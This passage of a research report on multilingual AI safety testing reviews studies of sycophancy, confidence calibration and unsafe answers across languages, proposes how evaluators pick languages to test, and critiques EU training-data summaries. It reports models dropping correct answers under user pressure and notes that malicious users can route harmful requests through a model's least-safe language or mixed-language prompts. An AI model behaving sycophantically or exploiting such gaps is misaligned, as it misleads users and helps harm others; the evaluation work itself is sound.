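Shah and colleagues avoided free text because models often write badly in low-resource languages, and a reader can't always tell whether a garbled answer agrees with the user. The choice also ruled out closed models, whose developers don't provide the necessary probabilities.

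The researchers divided the languages into 19 high-resource ones, 14 low-resource ones and five "zero-shot" ones that are almost absent from the usual later training data: Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia. These are the shares of prompts on which each model preferred the agreeing reply:

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
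| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model was most sycophantic in the zero-shot languages. Sarvam-M, built for Indian languages, was no more sycophantic in the low-resource tier than in the high-resource one, probably because 11 of the 14 low-resource languages are South Asian. Resource tier does not reflect a developer's choice to focus on particular languages, which was also a problem with SeaLLM and Javanese. Sarvam-M's own language composition might have predicted the result, though its tokenizer and later training also favoured those languages.

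A model that can't read Lao might pick the agreeing reply about half the time. Rates rising from 25% towards 50% could therefore result from failing comprehension as well as from growing sycophancy. Such a model may even pick the agreeing reply more than half the time, because in the published English examples that reply repeats more of the user's wording, and models tend to assign higher probability to repeated words. That could help explain rates above 70% on some dangerous topics in Khmer and Lao.

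The gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was also nearly the same for dangerous and harmless topics. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training gives no extra protection in neglected languages, but the result would look the same if the models didn't understand the prompts. Forced choice avoids having to score gibberish, but it doesn't ensure that models understand what they are asked.

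Translation could also explain some of the difference between tiers. The researchers used the translation system NLLB for 11 of the 14 low-resource languages and none of the high-resource ones. Two volunteers checked each language and agreed with each other 90% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many translations they approved.

Shah and colleagues also report that resource tier, language family and script together explain much more of the variation between languages than resource tier alone. But 13 of the 38 languages are each the only one in their script, so the statistical model can fit those exactly, whatever their rates. The paper also describes the link with tokenizers that split words into many pieces as causal, but Shah and colleagues didn't test this by changing any model's tokenizer.

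To separate ignorance from deference, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, first asked three models multiple-choice questions without pressure, then challenged their answers with remarks such as "Most people disagree with that answer." A model that drops a correct answer is sycophantic in the strict sense. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B on 100 general-knowledge questions per language:

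| Language | Correct before pressure | Correct answers dropped |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73% | 63% |
| Russian | 72% | 44% |
| French | 65% | 51% |
| Chinese | 64% | 32% |
| Spanish | 63% | 40% |
| Japanese | 52% | 25% |

Qwen was most sycophantic in its strongest language. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.89, but if scarce text explained the sycophancy, it would be negative. Llama 3.1 8B was most sycophantic in Russian, and GPT-5.4 mini was much less sycophantic than either model in most languages. None of the six languages is low-resource, so these results don't contradict the ones for Khmer and Lao, but they show that sycophancy can differ greatly between languages for reasons other than a lack of text.

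When a model changed a wrong first answer, the new answer was correct 40% to 45% of the time. A study that counted every changed answer as sycophancy would count those corrections as failures. Telling the models to reason step by step, or to work through the question in English first, cut strict sycophancy by 13 to 34 points. Since this involved no new training, missing knowledge can't be the main reason for the sycophancy.

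Free-text results are even less orderly. In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) presented three commercial models with 353 opinions about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism in six languages. GPT-4o mini agreed with 45% of the opinions in Arabic and 18% in English. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with 43% in both French and Chinese, 11% in English and 2% in Portuguese.

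Resource tier can't explain a difference that large between French and Portuguese. The counts also don't show whether a model would have agreed with the opposite opinion, so its agreement may not be sycophancy. It may express different views about atheism in Arabic and English.

### Confidence

To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by how confident it was, compare average confidence with accuracy in each group, and average the differences, weighted by group size:

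calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|.

If a model is 90% sure of 100 answers and gets 70 right, and 50% sure of another 100 and gets 50 right, its calibration error is 10 points.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the confidence of eight model families in over 100 languages, using the probability each model gave to its chosen answer. It also compared Llama 3's results on a reading test with each language's share of Common Crawl. Llama 3 had lower Brier scores in languages with more text, meaning smaller squared differences between confidence and correctness (rank correlation −0.59). Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better in those languages (rank correlation 0.66). This is the best evidence that a public measure of training text predicts any failure of honesty, although Brier scores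 also depend on accuracy.

Calibration error alone leads to a different conclusion, as Llama 3's results on a general-knowledge test show. A score of 50% in the last column is no better than guessing.

| Language | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | How well confidence separates right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% | 4.6 | 80% |
| Portuguese | 50% | 10.5 | 71% |
| Hindi | 40% | 28.3 | 62% |
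| Swahili | 32% | 23.8 | 61% |
| Yoruba | 27% | 8.2 | 58% |
| Chinese | 23% | 41.9 | 51% |

Llama's calibration error in Yoruba is the second lowest of the 15 languages tested because its accuracy was close to chance and its confidence was also low. Its confidence in Yoruba is well calibrated but nearly useless for telling which answers to trust. Its accuracy in Chinese is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with answer format rather than weak ability in Chinese.

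Eight of the test's languages also appear in the earlier estimates for FineWeb-2. Across those eight, calibration error correlates at 0.62 with a language's share of documents, so languages with more text tended to have larger errors. Without Chinese, the correlation is 0.43. Neither correlation is distinguishable from chance, but they show how much the conclusion depends on the measure.

Olmo 3 also fits the prediction poorly. Its calibration error was 28.7 points in English and averaged 27.2 in other languages, although its English-only mix would suggest a large gap.

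Later training can change calibration while pretraining stays the same. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, fine-tuned three base models on instruction data in high-resource languages and tested them in up to 42 languages. Tuning on one dataset raised Gemma 2 2B's average accuracy from 33% to 37%, but also raised its calibration error from 5 to 32 points. In Yoruba, which wasn't in the tuning data, confidence rose without any gain in accuracy.

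They then repeated the training with label smoothing, which stops a model from learning to put all its probability on one answer. Gemma's error fell to 4 points with almost no loss of accuracy. The other two models changed in the same direction, but much less. This experiment is closer to an intervention test than anything available for sycophancy or hallucination, and it suggests that later training is a cause.

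Zhou and colleagues also got better confidence estimates by reading probabilities from the models' earlier layers, chosen separately for each language. This reduced Llama 3's average error from 22.4 to 6.0 points without retraining. As with refusals, a model may contain a useful signal in a given language even when its output doesn't reflect it.

Most of these results come from multiple-choice questions, where answer length hardly matters. In free text, some methods average the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so a long run of predictable tokens can look like confidence in the facts. Zhou and colleagues also asked Llama 3 to answer open questions and state its confidence as a number. The calibration error was 27 points in English and 41 in other languages.

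People usually see a model's confidence expressed in phrases such as "I think" rather than in numbers, and speakers of different languages use these phrases differently. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted GPT-4o to include such phrases in its answers. In Japanese, 59% of the phrases expressed weak confidence, while in Mandarin 80% expressed strong confidence, roughly matching how speakers of those languages write. When GPT-4o used a strong phrase, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin.

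When bilingual people decided whether to rely on an answer, they were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than in English. Counting hedges would miss this difference and make the Japanese answers look safer. The researchers also used a Japanese version of the test that leaves out questions on US history, government and foreign policy. In tests that keep them, a model could look overconfident in Japanese partly because it knows less about American subjects in that language.

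## Choosing which languages to test

Thorough safety testing in a language requires native speakers to check the translations and label a sample of the answers. Few evaluators can pay for that in every language a model handles. Suppose an evaluator can afford to test ten languages out of about sixty. The ten should include the languages where the model gives unsafe answers most often, but the evaluator has to choose before measuring how often that happens.

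MSafeTemp's results can be used to compare rules for choosing languages. Neuwinger and colleagues published unsafe-answer rates in 59 languages besides English, so anyone can pick ten by some rule and count how many are among the ten where a model's rate is highest. They didn't make this comparison, and the scores below are new calculations from their rates.

### Each model's ten worst languages

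| | Apertus-v1.5-8B | Apertus-70B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yoruba 15.5% | Hungarian 24.0% | Swahili about 29% | Yoruba 16.0% |
| 2 | Hausa 11.1% | Croatian 21.5% | Albanian 25.8% | Nepali 15.7% |
| 3 | Zulu 9.0% | Bulgarian 19.9% | Bengali 25.1% | Japanese 14.5% |
| 4 | Swahili 8.4% | Serbian 19.7% | Greek 24.4% | Bengali 14.0% |
| 5 | Welsh 6.8% | Polish 19.5% | Urdu 24.0% | Turkish 11.5% |
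| 6 | Irish 5.0% | Bosnian 19.2% | Latvian 23.8% | Korean 11.0% |
| 7 | Basque 4.3% | Turkish 19.2% | Lithuanian 23.0% | Hausa 11.0% |
| 8 | Amharic 3.7% | Catalan 18.9% | Hungarian 21.9% | Swahili 10.5% |
| 9 | Tagalog 3.7% | Bengali 18.2% | Hausa 21.8% | Greek 10.2% |
| 10 | Bengali 3.4% | Georgian 17.4% | Estonian 20.4% | Welsh 9.8% |

(Olmo's Swahili rate follows from the averages. They imply that its rates in 58 languages, all but Zulu, add up to about 794.5. The other 57 add up to 765.5, which leaves 29.)

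Of the 59 languages, 28 appear in at least one column and only Bengali appears in all four, so no fixed list of ten would suit every model.

### How the rules score

Ten languages picked at random from the 59 would include an average of 1.7 of a model's ten worst languages (10 × 10/59). They would include four or more about one time in 18, so picking two or three of the worst ten is no evidence that a selection rule works.

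| Rule for choosing ten languages | Apertus-v1.5-8B | Apertus-70B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Least training text | 7 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Worst on the developer's earlier or smaller model | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Worst on Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 4 | – |
| Spread across language families (average) | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Fewest refusals of harmless requests | 9 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

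**Least training text.** The ten languages here are Yoruba, Zulu, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili, Irish, Welsh, Maltese, Luxembourgish and Swiss German. The first five are fairly safe choices. The choice of the other five depends on a judgement about which languages have the least text on the web, and Basque, Tagalog or Icelandic could replace any of them. Depending on which five are chosen, the score for Apertus-v1.5-8B could range from six to nine, and Llama's could drop to three. The other two scores wouldn't change.

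For version 1.5 the rule works very well. The ten languages it picks average a 6.6% unsafe-answer rate, close to the 7.1% for the best possible ten. For Apertus-70B the rule is counterproductive, since the ten languages it picks average 11.8%, below the model's 13.0% across all translated requests. An evaluator who followed it would have concluded that Apertus-70B was safer than it is, and would have missed Hungarian, Croatian and Polish.

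The order of languages comes from web text for all four models, so the scores again can't show whether a model's own disclosed composition would predict safety gaps better than free public figures.

**Lowest capability.** This rule has no row in the table because MSafeTemp doesn't measure accuracy in each language. The eight-language results from Atil and colleagues suggest the rule would do well for some models. For Apertus-70B, it would probably do about as badly as the rule based on training text. For it to score at all, the model's weakest languages would have to include ones such as Hungarian and Polish, which have plenty of text. The rule's most likely hits are Bengali and Georgian.

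The rule would also pick languages in which the model mostly writes harmless nonsense. A better version would consider only languages in which the model answers some minimum share of harmless questions sensibly, such as half, and then pick the weakest of those. Nobody has tested what that minimum should be.

**Worst results on an earlier model.** The developer's previous model, the original Apertus-8B, was a poor guide here to the languages where version 1.5 did worst. It was worst in Swahili, Armenian, Korean, Catalan and Basque, and only three of its ten worst languages were also among version 1.5's ten worst. In the later run, which seems to leave out garbled replies, Amharic, Yoruba and Zulu move into the earlier model's ten worst, and the overlap rises to five.

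None of Olmo-3.1-32B's ten worst languages are among the ten worst for the smaller Olmo-3-7B. The smaller model's worst languages have more text than the larger one's, so an earlier model of a different size may point to the wrong part of the list. Llama-3.3-70B, an older model from another company, was a better guide to Olmo-3.1-32B and Apertus-v1.5-8B than models from their own families were. With so few models this could be chance, but it is a reason to look at results for models from several developers.

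The 59 languages belong to 13 families, counting Basque as one. The scores for a spread across families and scripts are based on an evaluator who picks ten families at random and one language at random from each. For version 1.5, Niger-Congo and Basque are certain hits, because all their languages (Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu and Basque) are on the list. The chance of a hit is one half in each of the Afroasiatic and Austronesian families and 3/39 in Indo-European. That adds up to an expected 3.1 hits from all 13 families, or 2.4 from ten.

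A spread across language families also brings in many scripts, since Georgian, Korean, Thai, Japanese and Chinese each have their own. But Indo-European gets only one place for 39 languages, although it accounts for seven of Apertus-70B's ten worst languages. A spread is useful for learning how far safety training carries over to unrelated languages, but it is not much better than chance at finding the worst ones.

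Choosing the languages where a model refuses the fewest harmless requests scores best in the table, though evaluators don't normally use this rule. It treats needless refusals as a sign that the model has learned to refuse in a language. Apertus-v1.5-8B refused no harmless requests in Hausa, compared with 33% in Russian. The ten languages where it refused the fewest harmless requests include nine of its ten worst languages. The rule misses Tagalog and picks Maltese instead.

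This needs some caution because the harmless and harmful requests share templates, so the rule partly measures what it is supposed to predict. It also found only three of the ten worst languages for the original Apertus-8B and one for Gemma-4-31B, which refuses few harmless requests in any language. But it is the only rule here that found at least four of the ten for Apertus-70B.

### How good could a rule be?

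Which ten languages are worst also depends on the test. MSafeTemp's second set of requests covers 43 of these languages. Among those 43, the ten worst on the first set include only five to seven of the ten worst on the second, depending on the model. So even someone with the results of one large test would miss several of the worst languages on another. The few worst languages can be more consistent than the rest of the ten. For version 1.5, the four worst of the 43 are Yoruba, Swahili, Amharic and Tagalog on both sets.

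Differences near the cutoff are also tiny. Slovenian misses Apertus-70B's list by 0.3 points, so a single extra hit is not a good reason to prefer one rule over another.

### What failure rates leave out

An evaluator may have good reason to skip one of the worst languages if few people speak it. Apertus-70B gives unsafe answers at almost the same rate in Bengali (18.2%) and Georgian (17.4%), but Bengali has well over 200 million speakers and Georgian about four million. If speakers of both languages sent harmful requests equally often, the model would give more than fifty times as many unsafe answers in Bengali.

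The number of speakers is a rough guide to use, since many people write to a model in English or don't use it at all. Developers can count conversations by language in their own logs. Outside evaluators usually can't, though they can ask, or start from the countries where a company sells the product. With usage figures, a sensible priority score would be

priority = harmful requests received in the language × unsafe-answer rate × severity of the harm.

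Severity can change the order considerably, because models with similar average rates fail on different things. These are unsafe-answer rates by type of request, pooled across languages:

| Type of request | Apertus-8B | Apertus-70B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 25.1% | 11.6% | 17.0% |
| Cybercrime | 8.8% | 24.9% | 19.2% |
| Chemical and biological | 7.3% | 18.2% | 14.1% |
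| Harassment and bullying | 3.8% | 2.3% | 6.0% |

Apertus-70B has an average only about three points above Apertus-8B's, but is far more likely to help with cyberattacks or dangerous chemicals. For choosing languages, a breakdown by both language and type of harm would be more useful than a breakdown by only one of them. An evaluator should also check how useful the unsafe answers are, because confused instructions in broken Zulu are less dangerous than clear instructions in Polish.

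Requests that name local groups and events can change the order of the languages again. On these requests, Apertus-70B's rate in Hausa was 19.3%, twice its rate on general requests and higher than in any other language except Slovak. Each language has only about 160 such requests, so this ranking is rough.

The priority score works for ordinary users, who write in the language they speak. It fails for someone who wants help with a serious crime, because that person can translate the request into another language and translate the answer back. For such a user, the least safe language in which the model can still give a usable answer matters far more than the number of speakers. Version 1.5 looks safe with an average of 1.9%, but a malicious user could choose Yoruba, where the rate is 15.5%.

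Persistence makes things worse. Each of the 200 original requests has roughly 870 variants across languages, wordings and details. For Apertus-70B, Olmo-3.1-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, at least one variant of every request drew an unsafe answer. Even Qwen3.5-27B, whose average rate was 0.4%, gave one for 42.5% of the requests. (The variants differ in more than language, so language alone doesn't account for this.)

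Malicious users don't have to use only one language either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, lists dialects, mixed-language prompts and words written in another script among the weaknesses people can exploit. A test plan that names ten standard languages covers none of these. For the gravest harms, it seems right to search widely for any weak point, and to weight languages by use only for less serious harms.

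### How evaluators choose now

The largest official exercise used ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Vij and colleagues describe them as covering both high- and low-resourced groups. The choice also reflects who took part. Singapore, where Malay and Mandarin are official languages, led the work, and Japan, South Korea, France and Kenya participated.

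The International Network of AI Safety Institutes took its questions from three existing test sets, covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. According to its *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the tests were meant to prompt discussion of how well safeguards work across languages. The most useful findings, such as those on judge errors, are about method. The tests were not designed to find the worst languages and would not have been a good way to do so. Six of the languages tested, besides English, are also in MSafeTemp. Of these six, only Swahili is among the ten worst languages for Apertus-v1.5-8B and for Olmo-3.1-32B. Three are among the ten worst for Llama-3.3-70B, and none are for Apertus-70B.

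Singapore has also organised testing by region. The institute that published the report by Vij and colleagues describes an Asia-Pacific red-teaming challenge, in which people try to provoke bad answers. Singapore's media regulator ran it with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024. Its stated focus on cultures as well as languages can help find harms that translated English tests miss, but a regional exercise can't find a weakness in Hungarian or Hausa.

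MLCommons, an industry consortium, has added languages to its AILuminate safety benchmark one at a time. French came first, in February 2025, and insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported that Chinese and Hindi would follow that year. In May, MLCommons (2025) announced trial tests in Chinese and a partnership with NASSCOM, an Indian technology trade association, to develop a Hindi version and bring the benchmark to South Asia. Its description of its multimodal tests, which combine text and images, lists the existing text benchmarks as English, French and "limited Chinese". For the multimodal tests, it is exploring Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, with a pilot set of over 7,000 prompts. The developers write these prompts for each culture rather than simply translating them, and native speakers check them.

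MLCommons cites global reach and local partners as reasons for its choice of languages. These are good reasons, since a benchmark needs native speakers and a French result matters to many people. But French, Chinese and Hindi are on none of the four lists of worst languages above, and French was the safest of all 59 languages for both Apertus-70B (3.7%) and Olmo-3.1-32B (2.4%). A model could do extremely well in English and French and still answer a quarter of harmful requests in Albanian.

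### A staged procedure

Since no rule finds most of the worst languages for every model, the evaluator is better off testing many languages cheaply before choosing ten.

1. **Screen every language.** Give the model 50 varied harmful requests and 200 closely matched harmless ones in each of the 59 languages, using machine translation and a judge model. That makes 14,750 answers, about 7% of the number in MSafeTemp's full test of one model.

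2. **Flag the languages that look bad.** If the evaluator flags any language with at least four unsafe answers out of 50, these are the chances of catching it, assuming that failures are independent:

   | True unsafe-answer rate | Chance of a flag |
   |---|---|
   | 2% | 2% |
   | 5% | 24% |
   | 10% | 75% |
   | 20% | 99% |

With a model like Apertus-v1.5-8B, this would flag a handful of languages. With one like Apertus-70B, it would flag most of them, and 50 requests are too few to distinguish a rate of 14% from one of 19%. In that case, the evaluator should run another 150 harmful requests in the 25 worst languages before narrowing the list.

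3. **Look again at languages with few unsafe answers.** If the model also handles the harmless requests badly, the low rate may only mean that it can't write the language. The evaluator should record that language as untested, not as safe, and screen it again after every update. If the model understands the language but almost never refuses, it deserves a flag even with few unsafe answers.

4. **Fill the ten places.** A reasonable split is six flagged languages, two that many of the model's users write in, and two drawn at random from those that passed. The random pair gives some idea of what the screen misses. If several flagged languages are closely related, as Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian are, one place is enough to begin with. Training shares, where they exist, can break ties, and so can results from other developers' models.

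5. **Test those ten in depth.** Native speakers should correct the translations, write requests about local harms, and label enough answers to measure the judge's errors. This is also the stage for longer conversations, mixed-language prompts and the most severe types of harm. If a gap disappears once native speakers have checked it, its place can go to the next language on the list.

6. **Follow up on what turns up.** A confirmed failure in Croatian is a reason to run a larger screen in Serbian, Bosnian and Slovenian. A failure in one of the randomly drawn languages means that the screen is missing things, and the evaluator should lower the threshold or improve the translations before trusting the other passes.

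The published results should list every language screened, with its rates and the reason for including or dropping it, so that nobody mistakes an untested language for one that passed.

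## What the law makes developers disclose, and what would help evaluators

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of what they trained each model on. The official form has a field for languages, which could give evaluators the figures they now have to estimate, but leading developers have filled it in with a sentence or two and no amounts.

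### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of both open and closed models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

For models released since 2 August 2025, the summary is due by the day of release. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might present new models as updates of old ones to get the later deadline. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

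Copyright is the main concern behind the summary, but the Commission also gives two reasons for it that are relevant to safety testing. The summary should let companies that build products on a model judge how diverse its training data is and protect linguistic diversity, and it should let researchers study the risks that come with the data.

The template has one field for the languages of the training data as a whole. Providers "describe the languages covered by the training data", with particular attention to the EU's 24 official languages. They don't have to list the languages or say how much of the data is in any of them.

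Providers report the total amount of text by ticking one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle band spans a ten-thousandfold range, and many large models already exceed it. Maynard compared the summaries of 11 models in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* and found SmolLM3, a small open model, in the same top band as Gemini 3 Pro. Under paragraph 22 of the Commission's notice, providers need not disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources".

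The emphasis on official EU languages leaves out most of the languages in which open models did worst. Official EU languages fill 11 of the 40 places in the earlier lists, which give the ten worst languages for each of four models. Five are on the list for Olmo-3.1-32B (including Greek and Estonian), but only one (Irish) is on the list for Apertus-v1.5-8B.

Two other parts of the template could reveal language composition indirectly. One requires providers to name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public text they used. If a provider named a well-documented corpus such as FineWeb-2 and had kept its proportions, an evaluator could look up each language's share. But a dataset in a single small language would rarely reach 3%. A provider with 10 trillion tokens of public text can leave out any dataset under 300 billion tokens, a threshold more than ten times the estimated total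 for Bengali in Apertus.

Providers that crawl the web themselves must also list the domains that supplied the most content, up to the top 10% of the domains they used. Evaluators could visit a sample of those sites and record their languages.

### What five developers wrote about languages

Anthropic has published a *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI has published a *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family in one document. Among open models, Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers Ministral 3 3B, and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus v1.5.

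The grades in the table, first for transparency and then for usefulness, come from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin.

| Model | Description of the languages | Languages named | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | A "diverse range of global languages", some with many speakers and some with "comparably lower volumes" | English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Basque, Breton, Korean | C, D+ |
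| GPT-6 Astra | "Strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of official EU languages and others | English | C+, D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro family | A breadth of languages, including official EU ones, "representative of the internet in general" | None | C+, C |
| Ministral 3 3B | Multilingual, with "broad representation of official EU languages" | None | C, C |
| Apertus v1.5 | Over 1,000 languages in 1,782 combinations of language and script, in the web's natural proportions | None, but links to the datasets | B+, A+ |

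Anthropic names the most languages, but it puts Korean in the same group as Basque and Breton, and "lower volumes" could refer to speakers or to text. An evaluator can't tell whether Claude's training data contained ten times as much Korean as Basque or a thousand times as much.

If Google's phrase means that the company kept the web's language proportions, public web statistics would be a good substitute for Google's own figures. But it could also just mean that the data includes most of the languages people use online.

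OpenAI's most useful hint is in the form's section on synthetic data. The company used AI models to generate extra text for languages and subjects where specialised data was scarce, so GPT-6 Astra probably had more text in some languages than their share of the web would suggest. OpenAI doesn't identify those languages, though they are the ones where disclosure could improve on public statistics.

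Only the Apertus summary lets an evaluator work out an approximate ranking of languages, because the datasets are public. Even there, the token total for the smaller model is unclear. The Swiss institute gives the same total, 17 trillion tokens, for both sizes of the model, but Public AI's figures, mentioned earlier, imply about 17 trillion for the larger model and 19 trillion for the smaller one.

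None of the five developers identifies the languages of its safety-training data. The Commission's notice covers every stage of training, including alignment, but the template has no separate language field for the later stages. So readers could not tell from a description of more than 10 trillion tokens whether the data included a few thousand refusals in Hausa.

The AI Accountability Lab's grades are a poor guide to how much a summary reveals about languages. Google got a better grade for usefulness than Anthropic, although Google's summary names no languages and Anthropic's names seven. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes how evaluators check a summary against 242 criteria, such as whether an answer is clear and complete, and weight each by importance. The "usefulness" grade reflects whether people can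 find and understand the document well enough to act on it, for instance by enforcing their copyright. The researchers didn't design this grade for choosing which languages to test.

### Missing and vague summaries

Large developers were slow to comply. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Apertus team, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI, plus a similar document from Microsoft. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article on Tech Policy Press, reported that leading developers still hadn't published any summaries. SpeakLeash had used an optional field to mention that its data included the Silesian and Kashubian editions of Wikipedia, which is more specific than anything in the language field of the OpenAI or Google summaries.

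Many summaries appeared as the enforcement date approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count for early August. The lab's tracker has since grown to 80 summaries. It also lists 46 models without a summary that the lab believes should have one. GPT-5.6 Luna has a summary, but GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't. The tracker has no summary for any of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which had the lowest unsafe-answer rate outside English in the earlier comparison.

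Most of the summaries the lab assessed in August got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Researchers had trouble finding them, and OpenAI put its summary on a general help page, away from its model documentation. Several developers named Common Crawl as a source without saying which of its dated collections they used. None listed the websites they crawled, so evaluators can't use the domain list to estimate a language mix.

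Vague answers also make it easier to cover many models with one document. The Commission allows a provider to reuse a summary when its content would be identical for each model, and a phrase like "a breadth of languages" will fit almost any model. Google's summary covers at least eight models, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI applies its description to GPT-6 Astra and all later releases in that model's life cycle. This matters because even the two versions of Apertus-8B had largely different worst languages.

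The AI Office is investigating compliance, according to press reports cited by the lab. It can check whether a provider has filled in the form properly, but as Maynard points out, nobody outside the company audits the answers. The Commission had said it might revise the template before enforcement began. OpenAI's summary, dated a month after that, still follows the July 2025 version.

### Other disclosures

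The EU also has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that signing it is voluntary and that it covers other duties, such as having a copyright policy. Much of the documentation that the AI Act requires goes to regulators or business customers and stays confidential.

The technical documents that developers publish voluntarily are no more specific. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes in full the passages on training data for three leading models. For Mistral Large 3, the only information about languages is that the data covers "multiple languages and geographies". Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on openness, quotes the company's earlier policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." So the EU law has at least produced a document where there was none.

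California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets. Its list of required items includes the sources, the number of data points (in broad ranges) and any use of synthetic data, but doesn't mention languages.

A developer's own safety results could help more than any of this, but some developers combine all languages into one number. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports a +0.1% change in "multilingual safety" from Gemini 2.5 Flash. A small average change can hide a large change in one language. In a hypothetical test of 40 languages, if the rate of unsafe answers rose by 20 percentage points in one language and fell by 0.4 points in each of the others, the average would also rise by about 0.1 points. Neuwinger and colleagues, working outside the companies, published separate rates for 60 languages.

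### A list of languages

The smallest addition to the current law would be to require developers to disclose a complete list of the languages in their training data. This would take almost no extra work, because developers already use language classifiers to filter web text.

A list would mainly help a company choosing a model for a particular market. If Georgian were missing, a business in Tbilisi would know to test the model carefully or look for another. The list is more likely to mislead a safety evaluator, because a model can answer in languages that aren't on it. Olmo's developers selected English text, so their list might contain only English, yet the larger Olmo model gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of translated requests.

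Developers could also make a list useless by including every language they detect. A language classifier with 1,880 labels will assign a few pages to nearly every label, some by mistake. A minimum amount per language, such as 100 million tokens of distinct text, would exclude these traces. Developers should also say which languages they intend the model to support, since they may include a language in the training data by accident or decline to support one that the model handles well.

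### Tokens per language

If developers published the amount of training text in each language, evaluators could rank languages by exposure. The evidence so far suggests this would improve their choice of languages less than one might hope. Picking the languages with the least text worked for some models but not others, and free web statistics did about as well as the language shares from the models' own training data.

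The figures would be most useful where the mix of languages in a developer's training data differs from the web's. If OpenAI generated a large amount of Swahili training text, for example, an evaluator could check whether GPT-6 Astra was safer in Swahili than in languages with a similar share of the web. Such cases from several developers would allow a fair test of whether language composition predicts anything that publicly available figures don't.

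Researchers need the figures to explain results as well as to predict them. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (October 2026), Zhou, Yao and colleagues translated part of each of 190 harmful requests into Chinese and Spanish and compared how often four models refused. For example, in "write a script that can exploit vulnerabilities", they translated either the instruction ("write a script") or the harmful content ("exploit vulnerabilities") and left the rest in English.

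Mistral Small 4 refused 13.7 percentage points more often when the instruction was in Spanish than when the harmful content was in Spanish. In Chinese, the difference was 2.6 points. For GPT-5.4 mini, both differences were under 2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed differences of about 5 points in both languages, and DeepSeek showed one only in Spanish, but none of these three differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

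One possible explanation is that Mistral's model recognises harmful content less well in Spanish because of what its developers trained it on. Zhou and colleagues couldn't test this. They write that a test would require "language-resolved training information" and experiments that vary pretraining and safety data separately. The harmful phrases were also longer than the instructions, so the difference may simply reflect how much of the request was in Spanish. A list of each model's languages wouldn't help, since all four lists would include Spanish.

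Counting takes little work for a developer that has already sorted its text by language. Making the counts comparable is harder, because two honest developers could count the same text differently, and a dishonest one could choose whichever method looked best. Penedo and colleagues discarded almost 65% of the documents labelled Swahili, so a developer that counted before filtering could report nearly three times as much Swahili as it used. Repeated passes over the same text and machine translation can also inflate the total. The template would have to specify the unit and require developers to count only text that remained after filtering, listing distinct, repeated and translated text separately.

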